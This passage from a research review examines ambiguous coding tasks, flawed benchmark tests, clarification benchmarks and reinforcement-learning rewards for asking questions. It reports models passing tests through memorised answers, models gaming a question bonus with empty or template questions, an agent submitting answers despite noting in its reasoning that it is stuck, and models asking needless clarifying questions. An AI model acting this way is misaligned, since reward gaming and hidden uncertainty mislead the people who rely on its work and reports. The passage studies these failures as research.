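Unclear statements and suspect tests overlapped heavily. Since 61.1% of the tasks had suspect tests and only 68.3% were removed for any reason, at most 7.2% had an unclear statement but acceptable tests. One would expect this overlap if tests written for one reading of an ambiguous statement are unfair to solutions that follow another. SWE-bench therefore contained few ready-made ambiguous tasks with reliable scoring.

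The screened set still had many defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, and the true share could be higher because the engineers did not audit the other 362.

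Most of these flaws were unstated requirements in the tests rather than ambiguities, so a reader could understand the problem statement perfectly and still fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced details of the programmer's own solution. One issue clearly asked for a diagram tool to show the types that programmers had declared in their code, but the tests relied on a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the statement. For example, an issue in the sympy mathematics library described one bug, while the tests covered three that a programmer had fixed together.

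OpenAI had recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the set's 731 public tasks. Human-supervised agents found 200 of them (27.4%) broken, and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). The defects included strict tests, tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass, and underspecified or misleading statements.

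The company now used "underspecified prompts" for the category it had called "wide tests" in February. Both names describe a mismatch between the task statement and what the tests check, which a builder could fix by changing either the statement or the tests. The headline percentages therefore measure how many tasks have unreliable scores, and they overstate how many have ambiguous statements.

Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, models must have passed some of them. Weak tests may explain part of this, and memory may explain more. In SWE-bench Verified, one task's tests expected an `edit_only` parameter that the task statement didn't clearly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from a later version of the software. A verifier that checks for unstated details can therefore reward a model for having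 seen the answer.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, objects that benchmarks without ambiguous issues don't reflect how real developers work. OpenAI partly agrees about why the issues are ambiguous, noting that they were written for collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Discarding ambiguous issues makes the scores fairer, but it also removes the cases in which a good programmer would have asked for clarification. To study those cases, researchers have to give the model someone who can answer its questions.

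### The same issue with and without its details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified to compare three conditions: the agent received the full issue, a summary that left out the important details, or the same summary and a simulated user who could answer questions. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and played the user. As the user, it knew the full issue and which files needed changing, and it was told to admit when it didn't have the information.

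All six models tested did significantly better with a user than with the summary alone, but significantly worse than with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These results show that the answers were valuable, but not that the models could detect when they needed them. The researchers told the models that the user had hidden details and required them to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder still tended to skip the questions, so the researchers gave it a first stage in which it could only ask. The models almost never asked questions when they weren't required to.

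Models sometimes guessed correctly. Given only the summary of an issue about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled several technical standards, assumed that the existing cutoff at 70 was the problem, and wrote a correct fix. The result doesn't show whether the model reasoned well from general knowledge or had seen the issue in training.

The models' questions differed as much as human analysts' do. Llama asked the fewest, an average of 2.6 per issue, and they were often too general to help, such as whether any workarounds existed. DeepSeek asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. It got nearly as much information from an average of 4.0 questions as Qwen got from 6.0. Information was measured by how far the answers changed a numerical representation of the task.

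### Telling clear tasks from unclear ones

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each model a random mix of full issues and summaries and let it decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told the model to ask if anything was unclear. A stronger one warned that success depended on having all the details. The table shows how often each model asked:

| Model | Neutral prompt, full issue | Neutral prompt, summary | Strong prompt, full issue | Strong prompt, summary |
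|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ideal model would ask questions about every summary and none about the full issues. Only Claude Sonnet 4 came close, and only with the stronger prompt. Whether Llama asked questions had almost no relation to whether it needed to, since stronger encouragement made it ask about nearly every summary and full issue. Oddly, DeepSeek asked much less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly.

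Even the good scores may overstate the models' ability. The summaries were shorter and vaguer than the originals and lacked most of their code and error messages, so a model could have done well by asking whenever an issue was brief. Incomplete issues written by real users tend to contain more technical detail than these summaries, which could make the gaps harder to notice. The summaries also mostly test what Gervasi and colleagues call absence rather than ambiguity.

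### Gaps that appear during the work

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid the gaps more carefully. They planted three to five gaps in each task they took from SWE-Bench Pro and from BIRD, a collection of questions answered by querying a database in SQL. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% were missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no maximum time for a quick one. Another 36% were ambiguous, such as a question about "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% were contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that named southern ones.

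The agent could put questions to a simulated human, and its instructions told it to do so when the environment didn't hold the answer. The human's part was played by another model, which supplied the missing fact if a question was aimed at a planted gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The researchers scored the questions as follows:

```
precision = questions aimed at a gap / all questions asked
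recall    = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent can therefore score poorly by asking too many questions as well as too few.

In these results from April 2026, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

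| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent could ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
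| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The fall in success is large partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps finds all four in only 14% of attempts. Recall and precision therefore describe the models' judgement better than the success rates do.

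Claude and Gemini had lower recall on software tasks than on database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about general engineering practice that they default to common patterns, even when those are wrong for the project.

Many gaps became visible only once the work had begun, such as the unspecified lap length for the swimmer's device. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the statement of a database task but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A model told to ask all its questions at the start would miss most such gaps.

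### Noticing without asking

Low recall can mean that a model failed to detect a gap or that it detected the gap and proceeded anyway. To distinguish these cases, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and showed little sign of detecting that anything was missing. In the terms used for interviews, these failures were undetected incorrect disambiguations.

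In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the classifier labelled "alignment", one of its three broad categories, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro found many gaps in the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad to address them. Another model judged what went wrong, so these patterns are less certain than the counts of questions. If they are right, training to detect ambiguity would help the GPT models most, while Claude would also need to act on the ambiguity it detects.

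### Newer models and real users

The April scores soon went out of date. In June 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Scale AI's public ranking, had Claude Opus 4.7 first, solving 27.7% of all tasks when it could ask questions. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. The October scores are unlabeled, but if they are still the share of tasks solved, the best score nearly tripled in about four months.

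Such a rapid rise makes it hard to argue that language models inherently can't tell when to ask, but its cause is unclear. The newer models may have better judgement in general, or their developers may have trained them on similar tasks. Trinh and colleagues had shown that such training could improve a smaller model's questions. Two thirds of the benchmark's tasks are also public, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

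A model that scores well on this benchmark may still ask poor questions in ordinary use. Every task contains gaps, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can recognise when a task is clear enough to finish without help. Each gap has one definite answer, which the simulated user supplies at once. Real users may be away from the keyboard, have forgotten the answer or, like some of the customers in Ferrari's interviews, not yet have decided what they want. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may also be more cooperative than a real one.

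Trinh and colleagues claim that commercial agents rarely ask questions at the right time, although products such as Claude Code include a tool for asking them. They cite remarks by the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Andrew Ng but no counts from real sessions. Counts alone would be hard to interpret, because an agent that seldom asks may be guessing recklessly or may have a user who writes clear instructions. Researchers would also need to know how often users had to correct an interpretation the agent had chosen without asking.

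Both experiments also score only questions and finished work, and give no credit for surfacing an ambiguity by stating an assumption. Suppose an agent counts pit stops shorter than 25 seconds as quick and notes this beside its answer. If the user had 23 seconds in mind, the agent fails just as it would have without the note, even though the note would let the user see the mistake and correct it immediately.

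## Whether to keep ambiguous training tasks and reward models for raising the ambiguity

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the verifier accepts only one reading of an ambiguous task and the model cannot ask which one is meant, training rewards lucky guesses. Developers could avoid this by discarding the task.

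The case for exploring ambiguity in interviews suggests that a developer could instead keep an ambiguous task and reward the model for raising the ambiguity. If ambiguities often point to something the user knows but hasn't said, a model that learns to ask about them should produce better results, as an analyst does. This reasoning holds only if training is enough like an interview.

### How far training resembles an interview

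In an interview, the person who used the puzzling phrase is present and normally knows what they meant. Most training tasks don't include that person, and some never had anyone who knew the answer. For example, the scikit-learn user who asked about the "copy" setting couldn't have told a model that the project's programmers would decide to retire it.

Developers usually train models with a simulated user, which can pass on only what somebody has already written down. This lets a model practise recovering recorded facts, but gives it little practice in helping people work out what they want, as the analyst did for the physician who changed the main goal of his software.

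A model's uncertainty is also a doubtful guide to what the user left out. It may arise because a request has two readings or because the model lacks information about the subject, and only the first is a reason to ask the user. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) provide some evidence on this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They trained small models on factual questions people had typed into Google. Many of these questions had several correct answers, depending on how one read them, and the researchers treated each answer as the one a different user wanted.

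During training, a simulated version of each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the researchers checked whether the final answer was the one that user expected. They ranked a clarifying question above a direct answer only if it satisfied more users. After training, one model asked for clarification on 56% of the test questions. Its decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could already answer correctly (61.9%, compared with 55.4% at random).

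The model had apparently learned to ask when a reply would help it, which is different from asking when the request is ambiguous. When a version of the model always asked, the replies improved its answers even to unambiguous questions. The simulated users already knew the answers to their own questions. The researchers threw out any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can still narrow the possibilities. A real person who asks who wrote a song can't give that kind of hint, because they don't know the answer.

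*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a setup that could separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The agent reports numerical uncertainty signals with every action, and each task has separate labels for whether it was underspecified and whether the agent succeeded. A signal that predicted failure equally well on clear and unclear tasks would be a poor reason to ask the user for clarification.

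Customers lose patience with questions, but a simulated user keeps answering unless the developer penalizes the model for asking. An analyst also normally wants to know what the customer meant, because the customer will eventually see the product. But training adjusts a model by its score alone, so if the tests accept only one reading, the model can score just as well by learning what tests usually accept as by learning what the user meant.

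### When asking pays

Suppose that a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The model earns 1 for carrying out the intended reading and 0 for the other. It can also ask, at a cost of c, and get a reliable answer:

```
Guess the likelier reading:   0.7
Ask first:                    1 − c

Asking pays if 1 − c > 0.7, that is, if c < 0.3
```

In general, a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is smaller than the chance that the best guess is wrong. If the model gets a usable reply only half the time, the limit on that penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.15, because the model still has to guess the other half of the time.

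The limit rises when a wrong guess does damage. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that an agent acting too early on a vague request can make irreversible mistakes. If a wrong reading carries a penalty of L instead of 0, asking is worthwhile when c < 0.3 × (1 + L). For an agent about to delete customer records, L could be very large. A verifier that gives 0 to every failed attempt scores a lost database the same as a minor error, so training on its scores will make the model ask too seldom about dangerous actions.

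The calculation also assumes that the verifier checks for the reading the user intended. If the tests always accept the first reading, although 30% of users mean the second, the model soon learns to pick the first and gets a reward of 1 without asking. Any penalty for questions then means that asking lowers the reward, and once the model is in use, it will misread three requests in ten without checking with the user.

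To prevent this, a developer can include the same wording several times, each time with a different hidden intention, and score each attempt against the intention assigned to that copy. Zhang and colleagues did this by treating each correct answer as the one a different user wanted. This is harder with software because each additional interpretation needs its own tests.

A developer can also reward the flag itself. Let p be the probability, in the model's estimation, that a task is ambiguous. The model earns r for flagging an ambiguous task, loses d for flagging a clear one, and gets nothing for staying silent:

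```
Flagging pays if p × r − (1 − p) × d > 0, that is, if p > d / (r + d)

r = 1, d = 0.5:   p > 1/3
r = 1, d = 1:     p > 1/2
r = 1, d = 2:     p > 2/3
```

With the first pair of values, a model does best by flagging every task it considers more than one-third likely to be ambiguous, so up to two thirds of the flags near that boundary will be mistaken. The reward also doesn't depend on how much an ambiguity matters. Flagging "within a month", when the customer would accept any month, earns as much as flagging an unclear instruction to delete records.

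These calculated thresholds show what a reward encourages, but a model may not learn to estimate the probabilities well enough to follow them.

### Rewarding questions that help

Early work rewarded questions by their effect on the final answer. In *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), a model received an everyday request, such as how to prepare for a job interview, from a simulated user with an invented biography. GPT-4 used the biography to write an ideal answer. The researchers sampled ten conversations for each pair of request and user, kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable, and trained the model on it. After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's in 72% of comparisons.

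When the researchers trained the model only on the questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept generating questions. They fixed this by also training it to give answers at the end of the selected conversations. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead, its answers included made-up facts about users, because the ideal answers contained details that had not come up in the conversations.

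The ideal answers sometimes included details that were hardly relevant to the request. One invented user, an astrophysicist, enjoyed sailing and had been exchanging mysterious letters with a stranger, and GPT-4's advice on her job interview mentioned both. Rewarding a model for making that text more probable encourages it to elicit her hobbies, which are unstated knowledge but of little use for interview advice. The experiment also rewarded asking in every conversation, so it could not teach the model when a request was clear enough to answer at once.

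In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) continued each conversation for a few turns with GPT-4o mini as the user, then scored the outcome for task success, interactivity and the amount of text it took. A model could therefore raise its score by asking a question before answering. When a user wanted a function to split a text file into words, for example, the untrained model also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked which splitting method the user preferred.

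Training raised the share of coding tests the model's code passed from 9.3% to 13.0%. Instructing the original model to ask questions raised it to 11.0%. The researchers also had 201 people write documents with one of the models. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and the work took 10.4% less time. This is the best evidence here that such training can help people. But most writers welcome suggestions on a blog post, and the reward covered much more than clarifying questions.

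### Charging for bad questions

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases part of the model's reward on how much effort its questions require from the user. A language model rewrote precise tasks as vague ones, and a simulated user kept the precise versions. The main coding task was to find which functions in a program needed to change. A question took *low* effort if the precise version contained the answer, *medium* effort if the user had to think and then say "I don't know", and *high* effort if the user would have had to do extra work, such as reading the code. The reward fell by 0.1 for each medium-effort question and by 0.5 for each high-effort one, and rose by 0.05 if all the questions took low effort.

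In the example with two readings, the penalty for a high-effort question is larger than the 0.3 that an answer is worth, so the model does better to guess. The penalty for a medium-effort question is smaller than 0.3, but the question brings no information. The model can't reliably predict which kind of question it is asking. If the only possible replies are an easy answer and "I don't know", and we ignore the small bonus, asking is better than guessing when the chance of an easy answer is above one in four.

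The researchers also trained the model with different combinations of rewards. Adding a reward for question quality to the task reward raised the share of low-effort sessions from 42% to 87%, while the task score barely changed, from 56.8 to 55.5. The added reward therefore reduced the burden on the simulated user without improving the model's performance on the task.

Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the fully trained model, which had also learned to follow users' preferences about how to interact. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the untrained models, and participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of its sessions. They rated it 3.75 overall, higher than the model it was based on (3.45) and about the same as GPT-5 (3.79). Some complained of excessive or generic questions, and of a model that kept returning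 to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail.

### Rewarding the decision to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) comes closest to testing a reward for raising the ambiguity. Its main data are questions about tables in financial reports. Human annotators had labelled about 16% of the questions ambiguous. One example is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", beside a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that asked only for "more context" got the question repeated back and then gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

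The researchers gave a reward for the final answer and two additional ones. The first was for useful replies. A fixed copy of the model estimated the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earned more if the reply raised that probability. The second depended on whether the model had asked at all:

| | The model asks | The model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
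| **Ambiguous question** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear question** | −0.3 | 0 |

Considered alone, this bonus favours asking when the probability of ambiguity exceeds one third. This is the same threshold as with r = 1 and d = 0.5, although here the model also loses by staying silent on an ambiguous question. Removing the additional rewards one at a time shows what each contributed:

| Rewards used | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
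|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.68 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and useful replies | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and decision to ask | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| All three | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |

When rewarded only for correct answers, the model rarely learned to ask questions, even though a helpful user was available. Adding a bonus for asking made it ask more often and also improved its answers, unlike the reward for question quality in Sun's experiment. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

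Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, apply the approach to software. They trained a small model only to ask questions, which a simulated user answered before a separate, larger model started to write code. Running the larger model after every set of questions would have taken too much compute during training. They instead rewarded each set for not asking for facts already in the description, not repeating standard wording, being answerable by the user, and concerning the kinds of information that had mattered most in an earlier analysis.

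| Condition | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | none |
| Questions from GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Questions from the trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full description | 41.6% | none |

The trained model's questions closed three quarters of the gap in success rate between the vague and full descriptions. It solved only three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, but asked about 40% fewer questions. When it was trained without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate was 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that questions the user can't answer do harm by cluttering what the coding model has to read.

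### Needless questions

The most immediate objection to rewarding a model for asking questions is that it will ask too many. The model that Li and colleagues trained asked for clarification on 26% of clear questions. Wu and colleagues' model, tested on conversations about short passages, did so on 28%.

Those rates are worse than they look because most questions are clear. If 160 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, as in the financial data, the model that Li and colleagues trained asks users to clarify about 140 of those and about 218 of the 840 clear ones. About six in ten of the users it asks had therefore already been clear.

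Li and colleagues advise developers to adjust the size of the bonus for their own users. However, scaling all its values together changes only how much the bonus counts relative to the answer, and the threshold stays at one third. To discourage needless questions, a developer would have to raise only the penalty for them. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 moves the threshold to one half, though the model will then probably miss more real ambiguities.

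A stated assumption is another way to reduce interruptions. Let f be the cost of reading a short note about the assumption, and k the cost of correcting the work if the assumption is wrong. In the example with two readings:

```
Ask first:                             1 − c
State the likelier reading, continue:  1 − f − 0.3 × k

c = 0.1, f = 0.01, k = 0.2:   0.90 for asking, 0.93 for the assumption
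c = 0.1, f = 0.01, k = 1:     0.90 for asking, 0.69 for the assumption
```

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a sensible rule. An agent should state its assumption and carry on when the user can easily correct the result, and ask first when the work would be hard to redo or impossible to undo. None of these training studies rewards the model separately for stating an assumption. Zhang and colleagues mention a related option for later research, which is to answer every likely reading when there are only a few.

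### Flags raised for the reward

A model could also learn to ask questions that only look useful, and researchers have observed several versions of this. In the software experiment, a model that had read that a build failed with exit code 1 might ask which exit code the build returned. The question scored well for answerability because the user could easily answer it, but the answer added no information. Other questions were templates about software versions that would fit almost any bug report.

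In the clearest case, Li and colleagues trained a smaller version of their model with a bonus for asking but no reward for useful replies. It learned to collect the bonus, asking about as often as the version trained with both. But it did not learn to use the conversation, and the quality of its answers after asking fell to nearly zero.

A reward for the wording of questions would be especially easy to exploit. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which studies questions about images, rewards a clarifying question partly for following patterns such as "what" or "which" and for containing keywords tied to the type of ambiguity, such as "country". A question can meet those conditions and still ask for something the user has already said.

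The experiments also suggest fixing this by rewarding the model for what the reply contributes. Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked for redundant questions first, so that a model couldn't earn the later rewards with them. But any such check relies on another model's judgement or on a known correct answer. If the simulated user gives away too much, a reward for informative replies will favour questions that get the user to reveal the answer.

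### Users who know everything

All of these experiments used simulated users with privileged information. Zhang's users had the target answer, Li's had the true intention behind the question, and the user in the software experiment had the complete description. A real user who has just reported a bug may know much less.

A model can also adapt to the habits of one simulated user. When Andukuri and colleagues replaced the model that simulated their users, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers fell from 72% to 65% with one replacement and never rose above 62% with another. Sun and colleagues found less variation with four other models as simulated users.

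Simulated users could be more realistic. Sun's could at least say "I don't know", and a developer could also have them answer late, misunderstand the question or change their minds. Tests with people are a better check but need similar care. The programmers in Sun's study were also unusually well informed, because they could see the full problem description and the correct fix.

### Ambiguity made by deleting text

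Researchers often create unclear tasks by removing information from clear ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes LHAW, a benchmark with 285 underspecified task variants, and both software experiments discussed here trained models on descriptions that a language model had made vaguer. This method is convenient because the original description supplies the missing answers. But as with the shortened issues in *Ambig-SWE*, the resulting ambiguity is mostly missing information, and a model might learn to recognise signs of rewriting instead of noticing what is missing.

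After training, Sun's model asked questions about 100% of the vague coding tasks and seldom about the precise ones. It may have learned to judge very well when a task needs clarification, or it may have learned to recognize the style in which a particular model writes vague prompts. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues reduced the danger by using different models to write the vague training and test descriptions, and by taking the two sets from different software projects. They also checked 50 of the test descriptions by hand to see whether they could pass for real bug reports. A stronger test would use requests that real people had unintentionally made unclear. Zhang's and Li's data are closer to that, but they consist of short factual questions, where a misreading leads to one wrong answer rather than a week of wasted programming.

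### Labels that depend on the reader

A penalty for flagging clear tasks requires someone to decide which tasks are clear. Human reviewers of interviews seldom flagged the same remarks, and people who label questions have similar trouble agreeing. Zhang and colleagues report that about 10% of the training questions and 42% of the development questions in their Google data had several distinct answers. Another group of annotators, who searched specifically for other readings, judged about 56% of such questions ambiguous. The questions are of the same kind, so the difference must come largely from how many people examined them and what they were looking for.

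Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus reflects the annotators' judgements, so a model may work less well for people who phrase things differently. If the annotators all work in finance, for instance, they may label as clear a term that puzzles everyone else, and training will penalise the model for asking about it.

A developer could replace the yes-or-no label with the share of readers who chose each meaning. The model would then get a small reward for flagging an ambiguity if nine of ten readers agree, and a large one if they split evenly. Zhang's method avoids the label by checking whether a question helps more users get what they wanted. Both methods account for ordinary disagreement better than a single label does, but they require several readers for each task. They also fail when all the readers share the same mistaken assumption, as the engineers did with the water level.

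### Discarding, repairing or keeping the task

A developer who finds an ambiguous task has three options:

| | What it requires | What the model learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discard it** | Someone to spot the ambiguity | Nothing from this task | The model seldom meets unclear requests in training |
| **Repair it** | The intended reading, and tests that match it | To do the task as described | The repair may preserve a misreading |
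| **Keep it and change the reward** | A user who can answer, a price on questions, and clear tasks for comparison | To notice the gap, ask about it and use the answer | Needless or empty questions |

Keeping the task with its old reward is worse than any of these options if the tests accept only one reading, because the model can then improve only by guessing that reading.

Discarding ambiguous tasks takes the least effort, and is often right for a benchmark that should measure programming skill alone. But a model trained only on clear tasks gets no practice with ambiguous ones. The experiments show that training on ambiguous tasks with a suitable reward can change how models behave. They don't show that discarding these tasks causes harm, since a model could learn to ask for clarification from a separate set of examples.

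Keeping ambiguous tasks in training and rewarding a model for raising the ambiguity can make it worse at clear tasks. When Sun and colleagues tested their model on full programming tasks, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague descriptions but fell from 55.8% to about 53% with precise ones. The fall is small and could be due to chance, but a developer should still measure it, because most of a model's users may write clearly.

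Repairing ambiguous tasks also works well with keeping the originals. To repair a task, someone has to find out what its author meant, preferably while the author can still be asked, and then write a clear version. The simulated user can base its answers on the clear version, and the model can be trained to ask about the original but proceed on the nearly identical clear one. Because a person wrote the original wording, the pair also avoids the artificial vagueness that comes from deleting text.

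How to handle an ambiguous task depends mostly on whether anyone knows the intended reading and whether the choice of reading matters. If the author would accept either reading, the verifier should accept both, and the model should not be penalized for choosing one without asking. If the author meant one of them, the developer can repair the task and keep both the original and the repaired version. If the choice matters but nobody can say which reading was right, the finished work can't be tested fairly. The task could still be used to reward the model for accurately flagging the ambiguity, provided that the model gets no credit for completing it.

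None of these training experiments compares the three options on the same tasks. A direct comparison would start with several hundred requests that were ambiguous when people wrote them. One model would train without these requests, a second on repaired versions, and a third on the originals with a simulated user and a penalty for each question. All three would also train on the same clear tasks and use the same amount of computing. People with unfinished ideas of their own would then use each model. The researchers would count the needless questions, the requests the model misread without asking about them, and the corrections people had to make afterwards.
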